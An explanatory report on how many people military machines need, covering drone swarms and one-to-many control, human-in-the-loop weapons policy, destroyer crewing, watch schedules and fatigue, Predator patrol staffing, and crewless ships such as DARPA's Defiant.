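# Human control of military machines: from many people per machine to many machines per person

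## What do many-to-one and one-to-many control mean?

Armed forces vary widely in how many people they assign to a machine. A destroyer, a large warship that escorts other ships and fires missiles, has a crew of about 300. By contrast, a single operator with a screen can send out a group of drones and let software fly them. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that one person can control 100 drones today.

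The destroyer is an example of many-to-one control, in which several people together operate one machine. The drone group is an example of one-to-many control, in which one person directs several machines at once, setting tasks and limits while software handles movement and coordination. One-to-one control lies between these, with one person operating one machine. First-person view (FPV) drones, familiar from the war in Ukraine, usually work this way. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers the drone by hand.

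Many-to-one control can be remote. An uncrewed machine carries no people, but it may still need many of them elsewhere. The roboticists Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a pilot and a sensor operator who together fly one uncrewed aircraft to a good spot for viewing enemy targets. Both sit on the ground, but they are still two people controlling one machine. The same can be true at sea of an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a boat or ship that sails with nobody aboard.

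### Which people, and which machines?

Writers on this subject often quote a ratio, which depends heavily on what they counted. In their original 2002 classification, *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Yanco and Drury wrote the ratio as an unreduced fraction of people over robots. Two people with eight robots are recorded as 2/8, not 1/4, because two people sharing eight robots may work quite differently from one person alone with four. They also warned that the number alone gives an incomplete picture of how the people control the robots.

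For military machines there is a further difficulty, which is who belongs in the top half of the fraction. At least three answers are possible:

- **People aboard.** This is the natural count for a warship or a tank. For any uncrewed machine it is zero.
- **Operators on shift.** This count takes in only whoever is at the controls at a given moment. It yields the control ratio: the number of machines one operator directs at the same time, leaving out support staff.
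- **Everyone who keeps the machine in use.** This takes in the operators of every shift, the maintainers, the analysts who study what the sensors pick up, and the launch crews. Dividing that total by the number of machines gives the people per machine.

The number of machines in the fraction needs the same care, because a force normally owns more machines than it is operating at any one time. The rest are charging, in the workshop or in reserve.

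An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a navy has a coastal patrol unit with 24 uncrewed boats. Eight are at sea at all times, and one operator directs all eight. To fill that position around the clock, allowing for leave and sickness, the unit employs 5 operators. It also employs 6 analysts, 25 maintainers and 12 people who launch and recover the boats, for a total of 48 people.

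| People counted | Per boat owned (24) | Per boat at sea (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Aboard: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators on shift: 1 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| Everyone: 48 | 2 | 6 |

Every entry in the table is correct. An officer could truthfully report that the unit puts no sailors to sea, that one person runs eight boats, or that each boat on patrol requires six people. The claim that one person runs 24 boats would be harder to defend, since sixteen of them are tied up ashore, but a brochure writer could produce that figure by dividing the whole fleet by the one operator on duty.

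Now suppose that the unit used to need two operators on shift, each controlling four boats, and employed 53 people, 10 of them operators. New software then let one operator control all eight boats. This doubled the control ratio but cut the total staff only from 53 to 48, or about 9 per cent, because most of the staff were not operators. The control ratio can change a lot while the number of people per machine changes little, at least where support work makes up most of the labour.

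Tollast estimates in his RUSI commentary that trained drone operators make up less than half a per cent of the British Army, and notes that people often put Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at under 5 per cent of that country's forces. He calls such figures misleading because drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare support each operator.

### Steering, supervising and pre-programming

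How many machines one person can handle depends first on what the person has to do for each of them. Under direct control, the operator steers the machine. Yanco and Drury measure the operator's involvement as the percentage of time a human must control the robot, with the robot carrying out its task on its own for the rest. They put intervention at 100 per cent for Robonaut, a NASA robot whose operator wore gloves to move its hands and glasses to see what it saw. For a robotic wheelchair the figure was 25 per cent, because the user chose the direction while the chair kept to the middle of the path and avoided obstacles. A person who must intervene all the time has no time for another machine, so direct control tends not to go beyond one-to-one.

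Under supervisory control, the human sets goals and limits and steps in when needed, but does not steer. An order might be to circle over an area and search it, or to look more closely at something a sensor has detected. Software then works out the route and keeps the machines out of each other's way. This makes one-to-many control possible, but the number of machines is still limited because each needs its supervisor now and then, and two may need the same person at the same moment. This limit is called fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can supervise before some of them wait unattended.

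Pre-programmed flight looks like one-to-many control but works differently. In a drone light show, organisers prepare every drone's path and timing before take-off. The drones then follow that plan, so hundreds can fly with hardly anybody at the controls. But nobody is directing them in response to events, which matters in combat because targets move, the enemy jams radio links and plans have to change. Tollast remarks that popular visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan sometimes draw on such shows. The size of a light show is therefore poor evidence of how many drones one person could direct in combat.

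### Approving an attack and stopping one

Software can control a machine's movement without controlling its use of force, so an operator may leave all the flying to software and still decide on every shot. Writers on the subject usually describe two arrangements for the use of force, both covered in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can carry out the whole attack sequence by itself, while a person watches and can intervene.

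If the operator is busy with something else or the radio link fails, the first arrangement prevents the attack because nobody has approved it, while the second lets it go ahead because nobody has objected in time. This difference matters more as the control ratio rises, because an operator with forty machines can give each one only a small share of their attention.

American policy, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes a similar distinction in slightly different words. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes systems with a supervising operator. The previous version had "human operator";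 as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new one drops "human" but defines an operator as a person. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so its wording may change.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected. Just Security points out that the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, as well as a single target. One approval can therefore cover several attacks. A rule that a person must approve each attack would be stricter than the directive's rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

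The same drone could operate under either arrangement, and its maker and the military that uses it choose between them. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop.

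Many critics of autonomous weapons want a firmer standard, usually called meaningful human control. Here it means that a person must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to direct and stop it. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. The American directive instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more exact.

### When is a group a swarm?

A swarm is a group of machines that share information and divide tasks among themselves. If one person steers or supervises several machines that do not coordinate with each other, that is one-to-many control, but the machines are not a swarm.

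Yanco and Drury illustrate the difference with two emergencies. In a partly destroyed building, a person tells a group of robots to find victims, and the robots divide up the rooms and compare maps to avoid searching the same place twice. At a chemical spill, a person sends several robots to different parts of the site, and each works independently. Their earlier paper has a military version of the second case, in which one soldier controls several robots and assigns each a different target to destroy.

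If an enemy shoots down one member of a swarm, the others can divide up its work, whereas an operator of independent machines has to notice the loss and find a replacement, which takes attention that was already short. A force might therefore hope for higher control ratios from swarms, although a swarm also makes it harder for the operator to know which machine will do what.

Even specialists use the word "swarm" loosely. Tollast first describes swarms as the software and equipment that let one operator control several platforms, then reserves the word for groups that react collectively to new situations without human help. He prefers "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for what exists now. When a government promises "AI-enabled swarms", as Britain's Defence Investment Plan does, it could mean either, and the two are technically quite different.

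### The claim

The broad claim is that machines will soon outnumber people in armed forces. Its best-known version comes from two retired generals, Clint Hinote of the US Air Force and Mick Ryan of the Australian Army, in *Empowering the Edge*, a 2024 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation that both men advise. They write that "the ratio of humans to uncrewed systems will flip", and soon. Two sentences earlier, they say more cautiously that uncrewed systems "may" outnumber the humans in military institutions within the coming decade.

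Hinote and Ryan observe that many uncrewed systems still need at least one operator each, and often more. They consider this too expensive, hard to staff with the right people, and dangerous, because the enemy can find and strike the places where operators gather. Software that lets one person direct many machines would reduce all three problems. It would also change what soldiers need to learn. Armed forces now train and organise people to control machines closely, and Hinote and Ryan expect this to shift towards people working alongside a larger number of partly independent machines. They concede that battlefield swarming was still at an early stage when they wrote.

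Richard Drake's 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, *One Operator, Many Platforms*, makes a narrower argument about mass, meaning the number of fighting units a side can field and replace. Cheap drones seem to offer mass at a low price because they are attritable, meaning they cost little enough that their owner can accept losing them. Drake argues that buying them is the easy part. If every drone needs its own operator, a force with thousands of drones needs thousands of operators, and human attention limits how many drones it can use.

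He gives three reasons for this. Training an operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, which becomes a serious burden when thousands need it. Drones also need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, a figure he takes from RUSI's Justin Bronk and Jack Watling. Each update may require more training. Every added drone also brings another video feed and another set of decisions, so a force ends up flying many separate sorties and has trouble combining them.

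Under one-to-many control, as Drake describes it, the operator would set objectives, authorise attacks and reassign the group as the situation changed. He expects three gains. Fighting power could grow faster than the number of operators. Small teams could work from protected positions and emit fewer radio signals that might reveal their location. And one person could combine several drones in a single attack, using one to find the target, another to confirm it, a third to strike and a fourth to jam or distract the defenders.

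Drake's company sells a remedy for the shortage he describes, which gives him a commercial interest in this conclusion but does not make his argument wrong. He has been managing director of Anduril UK since 2023, according to RUSI's profile, *Dr Richard Drake*. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the company aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy and that Drake regards its Lattice control software as the key to doing so. The company was also competing for British military contracts, including a £100 million project to test drones that fly with Apache helicopters.

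Governments are reorganising around uncrewed forces. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The two versions of the claim use different measures, and one could come true without the other. Hinote and Ryan's flip compares all the uncrewed machines in an armed force with all its people, while Drake's argument requires the control ratio itself to rise. In an army with 100,000 soldiers and 200,000 FPV drones in its stores, the flip would already have happened, even if each drone still needed its own pilot.

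## Why does a warship need hundreds of people?

An Arleigh Burke destroyer, the US Navy's main type, has a crew of 329 in its Flight IIA version and 359 in the newer Flight III, according to the Navy's fact file *Destroyers (DDG 51)*, updated in July 2026. *DDG 51 Arleigh Burke Class Destroyers*, a fact sheet from NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, gives a slightly lower figure of about 314. Only a small part of the crew is steering the ship or working its weapons at any given moment. The others are asleep, repairing something, training, cooking or waiting for their turn on duty, but the captain would need nearly all of them if a missile hit.

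The table also includes an older destroyer class, the Spruance, from a 2004 edition of the US Navy's *Destroyers*, and the two classes of aircraft carrier, from a 2021 US Navy fact file.

| Ship | People aboard | How they divide |
|---|---|---|
| Spruance destroyer (in service from 1975) | 382 | 30 officers, 352 enlisted |
| Arleigh Burke destroyer, Flight IIA | 329 | 32 officers, 27 chief petty officers, 270 other enlisted |
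| Arleigh Burke destroyer, Flight III | 359 | 41 officers, 27 chief petty officers, 291 other enlisted |
| Nimitz carrier | 5,000 to 5,200 | 3,000 to 3,200 ship's company, 1,500 air wing, 500 others |
| Ford carrier | 4,539 | Ship, air wing and staff together |

Destroyer crews have not shrunk much in half a century. A Flight IIA destroyer has 14 per cent fewer people than a Spruance, but Flight III, which has a more powerful radar for tracking aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time, has 30 more people than Flight IIA. A carrier is an airfield as well as a ship, so it is more useful to compare its crew with the number of aircraft it carries. A Nimitz carries 60 or more aircraft, with up to about 85 people for each, while a Ford carries 75 or more, with up to about 60 people for each. These figures do not include anyone ashore.

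### What the crew does

Three officers lead the people on duty at any hour on a destroyer. The Officer of the Deck is responsible for safety and navigation, and has sailors to steer, keep a lookout and plot the course. The Tactical Action Officer runs the combat systems, with operators who watch the radar and sonar and control the missiles, torpedoes and gun. The Engineering Officer of the Watch is in charge of propulsion, which on an Arleigh Burke is four gas turbines driving two shafts. The Navy's published figures divide the crew by rank rather than by job, so they don't show how many people do each job.

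A destroyer's weapons and sensors need more specialists than those of a simpler ship. It hunts submarines, shoots down aircraft and missiles, attacks other ships and fires cruise missiles at targets on land. Each of these is a separate trade, with its own equipment to operate and repair. The later versions also carry two helicopters, which need aircrew and mechanics.

Some of the crew also look after the several hundred people on board. Cooks feed them, storekeepers manage food and spare parts, and a small medical team treats the sick and injured. A smaller crew needs less of this support, so each operator the Navy can do without also slightly reduces the work in the galley.

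Unlike all of these, damage control, the fighting of fire and flooding, relies mostly on people who have another job on ordinary days, led by a few specialists. A cook may carry stretchers, and an electronics technician may hold a hose.

### The arithmetic of watches

A watch is a turn of duty at a post that somebody must fill day and night. If three people share a post, each stands watch for eight hours a day. Forty such posts therefore take 120 people. (Forty is a round number for illustration, not a Navy count.)

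Many ships allow more time between watches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officers for *Navy Readiness* (2021) and found that the most common schedule was three hours on and nine off. On that schedule each person stands watch for six hours a day, so each post needs four people and forty posts need 160.

The additional forty people increase the number of watchkeepers by a third but double the time available for the repairs, cleaning, training and paperwork that watchkeepers do off watch. Navy guidance issued in 2017 recommended a working day of no more than 12 hours. With three people per post, each has four hours left after standing watch, which gives the ship 480 hours of other labour a day. With four per post, each has six hours left, and the total is 960.

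This other work takes up more of the day than the watches do. In a 2020 Navy survey, which drew over 10,000 responses but was not a representative sample, sailors reported spending 20 per cent of their waking time on watch and 22 per cent on the ordinary work of their section. Meetings took another 14 per cent and individual training 13 per cent. Watches made up less than a third of working time, so software that took over every watch on the ship would still leave the crew most of their work, including maintenance and meetings.

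The Navy sets crew sizes by a similar calculation. Its Manpower Analysis Center measures how much work a class of ship produces at sea and in port, then works out how many sailors that requires, given the hours each can work productively. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) criticised the Navy for using an outdated standard week that may have overstated those hours, and for not measuring the work sailors did in port. The Navy then studied the full 168 hours of a sailor's week. Counting the work and hours more carefully raised the required crew of an Arleigh Burke by about 10 per cent, or 32 people.

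### Fire, flooding and the wounded

Better equipment can in principle reduce the number of people needed for watches and maintenance. The number needed for damage control is harder to reduce, because it depends on the size of the fire rather than on how well the ship runs on a normal day.

Fighting a fire below decks takes teams in breathing apparatus, with others ready to replace them when their air runs low. More people cool the walls of neighbouring compartments to stop the fire spreading. If a compartment floods, people must close it off, brace weakened walls and rig pumps. Somebody has to carry the wounded. Meanwhile, other crew must keep the ship moving and defend it, since the enemy may well fire again.

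In an invented example, a hit creates 80 damage control jobs, and steering, engines and weapons need another 60 people. The hit also kills or injures 40 of the crew, and 20 others have to look after the injured. A ship with 300 people has 240 left for the 140 jobs, so it can relieve exhausted teams. A ship with 150 people has only 90 left, which is too few to fill the jobs. Even if the hit killed or injured only 20 people on the smaller ship because fewer were aboard, and 10 others looked after the injured, that ship would have only 120 people for the 140 jobs.

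Fixed sprinklers, remotely operated valves and better pumps reduce the number of people needed to control fires and flooding. They help less if an explosion has cut their power or broken their pipes, so designers are reluctant to rely on them alone. An uncrewed ship avoids much of this problem because it has no crew to save and its owner may be willing to lose it.

The Navy accepts the principle. GAO reports that the Navy's 2019 crewing guidance called for enough sailors to continue operations in the face of casualties. But the Navy has not shown what the minimum is. Its officials could not give GAO an analytical basis for their crewing targets, and said they had not derived them from analysis or risk assessment. I think it is hard to dispute logically that damage control sets a minimum crew size, but the published figures do not establish whether that minimum is 150, 250 or 300 for a destroyer.

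### Attempts to sail with fewer

The US Navy's largest attempt to reduce its crews went badly. In 2001 the Navy began its optimal manning initiative, which cut the crews of surface ships to save money. By 2010 it had concluded that the cuts had harmed the ships' readiness, and it started putting people back.

A modernisation programme begun in 2010 was meant to cut the crews of older Arleigh Burke destroyers by about 100, to 240 officers and enlisted sailors, according to the Destroyer History Foundation, which cites a Navy fact file. Ten years later, the Navy concluded from workload studies that its destroyers needed an average of 312 enlisted sailors each, not counting officers.

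GAO compared costs from the start of the initiative to 2015. Personnel spending fell for most classes of ship, but maintenance spending rose by more than the amount saved, and the repair backlog grew. In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews*, GAO director John Pendleton said the subject illustrated the "no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch" adage.

It is less certain how much of this was due to the smaller crews. Navy officials blamed the crew cuts, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate their effects. Costs and backlogs kept rising for most classes after the initiative ended, which could mean that something else was the main cause. It could equally mean that the Navy had only partly restored the crews and was still catching up on years of postponed repairs. The better evidence that the smaller crews did harm is that the Navy reversed the policy itself, even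 though it had good reason to want the savings.

The Navy also designed new ships for small crews, including the littoral combat ship, a light vessel for coastal waters, and the Zumwalt class, a large destroyer with extensive automation. GAO reported in 2017 that crews on the Navy's new classes had grown as the service gained experience operating them, and might grow further.

The Ford carrier is a more promising example. The Navy designed it to operate with almost 600 fewer crew than a Nimitz, and the published totals differ by about that much (461 to 661 people). The designers replaced steam services with electrical ones throughout the ship, which removed pipes that sailors would have had to maintain, and chose other equipment that needs less watching and upkeep. Under optimal manning, by contrast, the Navy took people off existing ships whose equipment still needed looking after. Designing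 work out of the ship looks much safer, but it has to wait for a new class, and the Ford still has more than 4,500 people aboard.

### Shortages and sleep

The Navy does not fill all the positions that its own studies call for. GAO found that the gap between required and actual enlisted crew across the surface fleet grew from 8 per cent in October 2016 to 15 per cent in September 2020. For years the Navy understated this gap by comparing the number of sailors on board with the number of funded positions rather than required ones.

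On destroyers most of the growth came from the new, higher requirement:

| Average destroyer, enlisted sailors | Required | Aboard | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 277 | 274 | 3 |
| August 2020 | 312 | 264 | 48 |

The number of sailors aboard in 2020 was only 10 lower than before, while the requirement had risen by 35. The shortage therefore grew mostly because the Navy raised the requirement, which it did because the old one left out real work. Crews had presumably been doing that work all along or leaving it undone, so the destroyers were probably short of people even before the requirement rose.

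They lost sleep as a result. GAO's 2020 survey estimated that only 14 per cent of officers in critical watch positions got the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and that 67 per cent got five hours or less. The survey sampled only 143 officers and had a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, but the Navy's much larger survey found an average of 5.4 hours. More than four fifths of the officers were on watch schedules designed to let people sleep at the same time each day. These schedules left enough time for sleep, but the officers' other work took up that time.

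When GAO asked what stood in the way of managing fatigue, 61 per cent of the officers named a shortage of sailors as a moderate or great barrier, and 73 per cent named additional and administrative duties.

The shortage has continued. In 2023 the Navy was 13,674 sailors short of what it needed to operate its carriers, surface ships and submarines, according to NBC San Diego. GAO's Diana Maurer told the station that the Navy has five sailors for every six it thinks it needs. *Navy Readiness* (2024), a GAO report on maintenance by sailors, surveyed the executive officers, or seconds-in-command, of 232 ships. Some 63 per cent said repairs under way were moderately to extremely difficult to complete with the sailors assigned to them, and 75 per cent said repairs were similarly difficult for sailors who had to rely on the available classroom courses.

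GAO's other 2024 *Navy Readiness* report, on crewing data, found that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling posts meant for senior ones, so its figures may understate the shortage. The Navy partly agreed to stop doing this, but in May 2026 GAO was still waiting for proof that it had. By then the Navy had fully carried out one of the report's eleven recommendations. It has done somewhat better on fatigue, and GAO found in 2024 that it had completed four of the eight steps recommended in 2021. The Navy also told Congress that most deployed surface ships had met its fatigue goals, but Naval Technology, a trade publication, reports that officials could not produce documents confirming this.

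### The 2017 collisions

In the summer of 2017, the American destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain were in separate collisions that killed 17 sailors. A month before the Fitzgerald's collision, GAO had warned that smaller crews might be overburdened and working long hours, according to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021).

The Navy's two internal reviews found that overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed to that year's accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board also cited fatigue in both collisions. Sailors on watch on each bridge had slept little or not at all the night before, and the Navy had no programme to make sure crews got enough rest.

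According to GAO's summary, these inquiries blamed the condition and training of the people on watch. This does not show that a larger crew would have prevented either collision. GAO's 2024 report on crewing data went further, stating that crewing shortfalls contributed to the accidents. The connection is plausible but indirect, since fewer sailors means more work and less sleep for each. In June 2017 the average destroyer had 262 of the 278 enlisted sailors then required, or 94 per cent, which was not alarming by the standard of the time. The Navy later decided that a destroyer needed 312, which would have made the same crew 16 per cent short.

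The collisions are better evidence against running a ship with an exhausted crew than for any particular crew size. They are still relevant to proposals to cut crews further, because removing sailors without removing their work will leave the remaining sailors more exhausted.

### Many functions in one hull

Critics of large crewed ships point to how much a navy loses when one is out of action. If a destroyer sinks or has to return home damaged, the navy loses an air defence system, a submarine hunter, a stock of cruise missiles and two helicopters, and more than 300 lives are put at risk. An attacker who can fire enough missiles to get past the ship's defences needs only one or two hits.

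Ships this expensive are also few, so a navy can run short of them even without losing one. The US Navy has 11 carriers. In August 2026 it moved the USS George Washington from the Pacific to the Middle East, reportedly to replace the USS Abraham Lincoln. The move followed an outcry over conditions on the Lincoln during a deployment that included 250 days without a port visit, though Navy leaders dispute the accounts of those conditions. It temporarily left the western Pacific with no American carrier, according to Military Times' *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (2026). Two other carriers were in maintenance after deployments, and another was in a years-long overhaul. A fleet that spread the same capability over more ships would leave smaller gaps.

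Small craft cannot yet carry the same capability as a crewed warship. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in written testimony that available uncrewed systems generally lack the mix of speed, range, payload and functions common in crewed ones. Clark (2023) wants uncrewed systems to make up a larger share of the force, and grants that commanders can lose them with little regret. But he points out that they depend on other units for support, from navigation to logistics, and that the uncrewed vehicles then available could not handle missions that were both long and complicated. The technology has advanced since he wrote, so the exact limits may have changed.

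Part of the crew's work is repair. GAO called maintenance by sailors "the first defense against allowing small defects to become major material problems" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2024). A sailor can notice a leaking pump and fix it the same afternoon. If the pump fails on a boat with nobody aboard, the boat must have a spare, carry on without the pump or go home. This matters much more on a long deployment, such as the 326-day one that the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford completed in May 2026, than on a trip of a few hours.

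A crew can also make judgements on the scene. An officer can look at an unidentified boat, call it on the radio and decide that it is a fishing vessel, even when the enemy is jamming the links to headquarters. The advantage is smaller when communications work, because someone ashore could then look at the same pictures. The advantage also depends on the officer being alert. One officer who answered GAO's survey described seeing others become nearly senseless while trying to navigate safely.

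A ship can have some of these benefits without being crewed all the time. Clark suggested that the Large Uncrewed Surface Vessel, which the Navy wanted as a floating missile store, carry people for most of a voyage and run without them only for short periods.

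## Why do machines without crews still need so many people?

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are armed surveillance drones that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Air Force, keeping a single Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, roughly half the crew of a destroyer (Los Angeles Times, 2011). The Global Hawk, a bigger surveillance drone, took 300 people.

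The Air Force had moved the crew out of the aircraft, but most of the crew's work remained, and flights that could last most of a day added more. The US Navy is now trying to take the crew out of ships.

### One patrol, four aircraft

The Air Force assigns people to combat air patrols rather than to individual drones. A patrol here means watching one area around the clock. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* explains that this generally takes three drones in the region and a fourth at home for training. While one is over the area, another can be on its way to relieve it and the third can be in the workshop.

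A patrol begins at an airfield fairly near the area it will cover, where a launch and recovery crew gets the drone into the air by direct radio link. A second crew, usually in the United States, then takes over by satellite. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* lists a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator at the ground control station. The launch crew takes back control for the landing, because even the short delay on a satellite link could be dangerous then. The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations, and it keeps most of the crews at home.

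Each patrol has 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators, according to *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. If one pilot is at the controls at all times, each pilot flies about 17 hours a week on average, which leaves time for days off, courses and paperwork.

The drone sends back video the whole time, and analysts at other sites watch it and pass on anything important. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24* (2015) gives the number of people in each job. This table combines the same job at different sites:

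| Job | People per patrol |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video crew | 30 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Total | 212 |

Ten of the 14 pilots fly the patrol, and four handle take-off and landing. Pilots and sensor operators make up 13 per cent of the total. That total is higher than the Air Force's own, but the proportions are similar to those in the official figures that Time reports. In those figures, a Predator patrol has 76 maintainers and 52 analysts, and pilots and sensor operators make up less than 15 per cent.

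### What the 168 counts

Air Force statements don't clearly separate staffing for the Predator from staffing for the Reaper, although people sometimes quote 168 for the Predator and 180 for the Reaper. A release from the wing that flew both types, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave roughly 180 airmen for each patrol by several Predators or Reapers. An Air Force spokesman gave about 170 for either type in the magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, and General Philip Breedlove said 180 to 200 in its *The Reaper Harvest*. The differences probably have more to do with the date and who was counted than with the aircraft.

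All these figures are for a patrol. A patrol has 168 people and four drones, one of them on station, which is 42 people per drone, or 168 per drone on station.

The figure is also hard to compare with that for a crewed aircraft. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), Lieutenant General Steven Kwast said that a drone needs "much more architecture" than an F-16 squadron, and put crewed aviation at roughly 1.5 people per aircraft. He must have been counting only aircrew, since a fighter's mechanics alone would exceed that. Norton suggests thinking of a patrol's 20 pilots and sensor operators as a single aircrew. An AC-130H gunship carries 14 people and a JSTARS radar aircraft 21 to 34, and both spend far less time in the air. Part of the Predator's large staff is therefore needed for continuous coverage, which would take many people with crewed aircraft too.

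The number of people a drone needs depends heavily on how a force uses it, as the US Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, shows. Norton reports that a Gray Eagle company has about 128 people, including maintainers, and 10 to 12 aircraft, or roughly 11 to 13 people per machine. The Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, which reduces the launch crew. But the company also deploys as a whole, without spare crews to rotate, and flies only as many missions as its people and aircraft allow. Army units with satellite-linked drones often rely on analysts in the United States as well, who are not counted in the company's total. The difference between 12 and 42 people per machine is therefore a poor measure of how much labour automatic landing saves.

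Commanders kept asking for more patrols. The Air Force flew 33 before a 2009 push to expand, and eventually reached 65. At 180 people per patrol, the staff needed rose from about 5,900 to 11,700. The true number may have been higher, since Norton includes Global Hawk patrols in the 65. Breedlove called staffing these aircraft the Air Force's biggest personnel problem, and the Los Angeles Times reported that at least a dozen contractors were supplying people to fill the gaps. In its 2020 report *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, GAO was still urging the Air Force to track whether it was recruiting and keeping enough pilots and sensor operators.

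### One pilot, several drones

The Air Force tried early on to have each pilot fly several aircraft. In a September 2005 test over southern Nevada, one pilot controlled first two Predators and then four from one ground station, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The system flew its first mission over Iraq the following year. Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* reports that the pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three stayed near stationary targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

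As with the invented patrol boats, this would have saved little labour overall. Four patrols of 168 people each require 672 people, including 40 pilots flying the patrols. If one pilot could always fly four aircraft, ten pilots would be enough, and the total would fall by 30, or less than 5 per cent.

In 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, complained that each Predator still had its own crew, which he called a "very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* says that the Air Force had one station able to control up to four Predators but seldom used it on operations. In 2019 a senior director at General Atomics, which makes the Predator, told Janes that the company's earlier system for controlling several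 aircraft "was not adopted".

None of these accounts gives an official reason, but the design of General Atomics' later system suggests that extra crews have to be available to take over fast-changing tasks. The system lets a single pilot control several Reapers while they are travelling or doing routine surveillance. If one of them gets a strike mission or another fast-changing task, the pilot hands it over to a separate crew, according to a company description republished by UAS Vision.

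How many pilots this saves depends on how many aircraft are busy at once. Suppose 12 drones are flying, and one pilot can look after three quiet drones but only one busy one. On a day when three are busy, the force needs three pilots for those and three for the other nine, which is six instead of 12. On a day when eight are busy, it needs eight plus two, which is ten. A force that must be ready for eight busy drones can therefore do without only two of its 12 pilots, even if most days are quiet. It could manage with fewer pilots if it accepted that some requests would have to wait.

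General Atomics and the Air Force's special operations command tried again in December 2023. One crew controlled three Reapers at once using government-owned software, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024). This was a demonstration described by the manufacturer, so it shows that the controls work but not that the Air Force can run its daily patrols this way.

### Taking the engineer off the ship

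A drone lands after a day or so, and mechanics can then work on it. A ship may be at sea for months, and a crewed ship has people aboard who repair it along the way. The US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have worked in stages to remove those people.

Sea Hunter, a 40-metre trimaran that DARPA launched in 2016, could sail by itself but had room for people. During a voyage from San Diego to Hawaii and back, announced in 2019, people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The Overlord vessels, including Ranger and Mariner, were larger commercial ships that the Pentagon converted to sail without a crew. They could also carry people to handle problems that the software or machinery could not.

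Defiant, a 180-foot (55-metre), 240-tonne ship that Serco built for DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, goes further. Most Pentagon USVs are either too small to hold a person or converted from other vessels, according to Breaking Defense (2025). DARPA required that nobody ever be on board Defiant at sea, even during refuelling. Its designers could therefore leave out everything a crew needs, but they had to find another way to keep the machinery running.

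The usual answer is redundancy, which means carrying more machines than the ship needs. Suppose a ship needs two working generators, and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing during a three-month voyage. With two aboard, the chance that both last the voyage is 64 per cent. With four aboard, the chance that at least two last is 97 per cent. These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but a tank of dirty fuel could stop all four.

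Redundancy also gives the repair yard more to do. If all four generators wear equally, the ship comes home with 0.8 broken ones on average, compared with 0.4 if it had carried two. An engineer aboard might have repaired some of them at sea. Designers can reduce this work by using equipment that lasts longer between repairs and is easy to replace. DARPA (2025) says that Defiant's simple hull allows maintenance in nearly any port, including at small yards that usually serve yachts, tugs and workboats.

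DARPA designed Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention, but the ship has not yet shown that it can. According to DARPA, it spent a week in 2025 around a naval base at Port Hueneme in California, where it refuelled at sea, docked several times, and entered and left harbour under its own software. According to DARPA's log, it then covered another 1,000 nautical miles of open ocean, which takes a little over four days at ten knots. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve reliability, and the ship returned to the water in February 2026. Naval Technology reports that the final trials also covered updates to the software that controls the machinery. Such changes are normal for a prototype, but trips of a few days, with engineers waiting in port, are weak evidence that the ship could run for a year without people.

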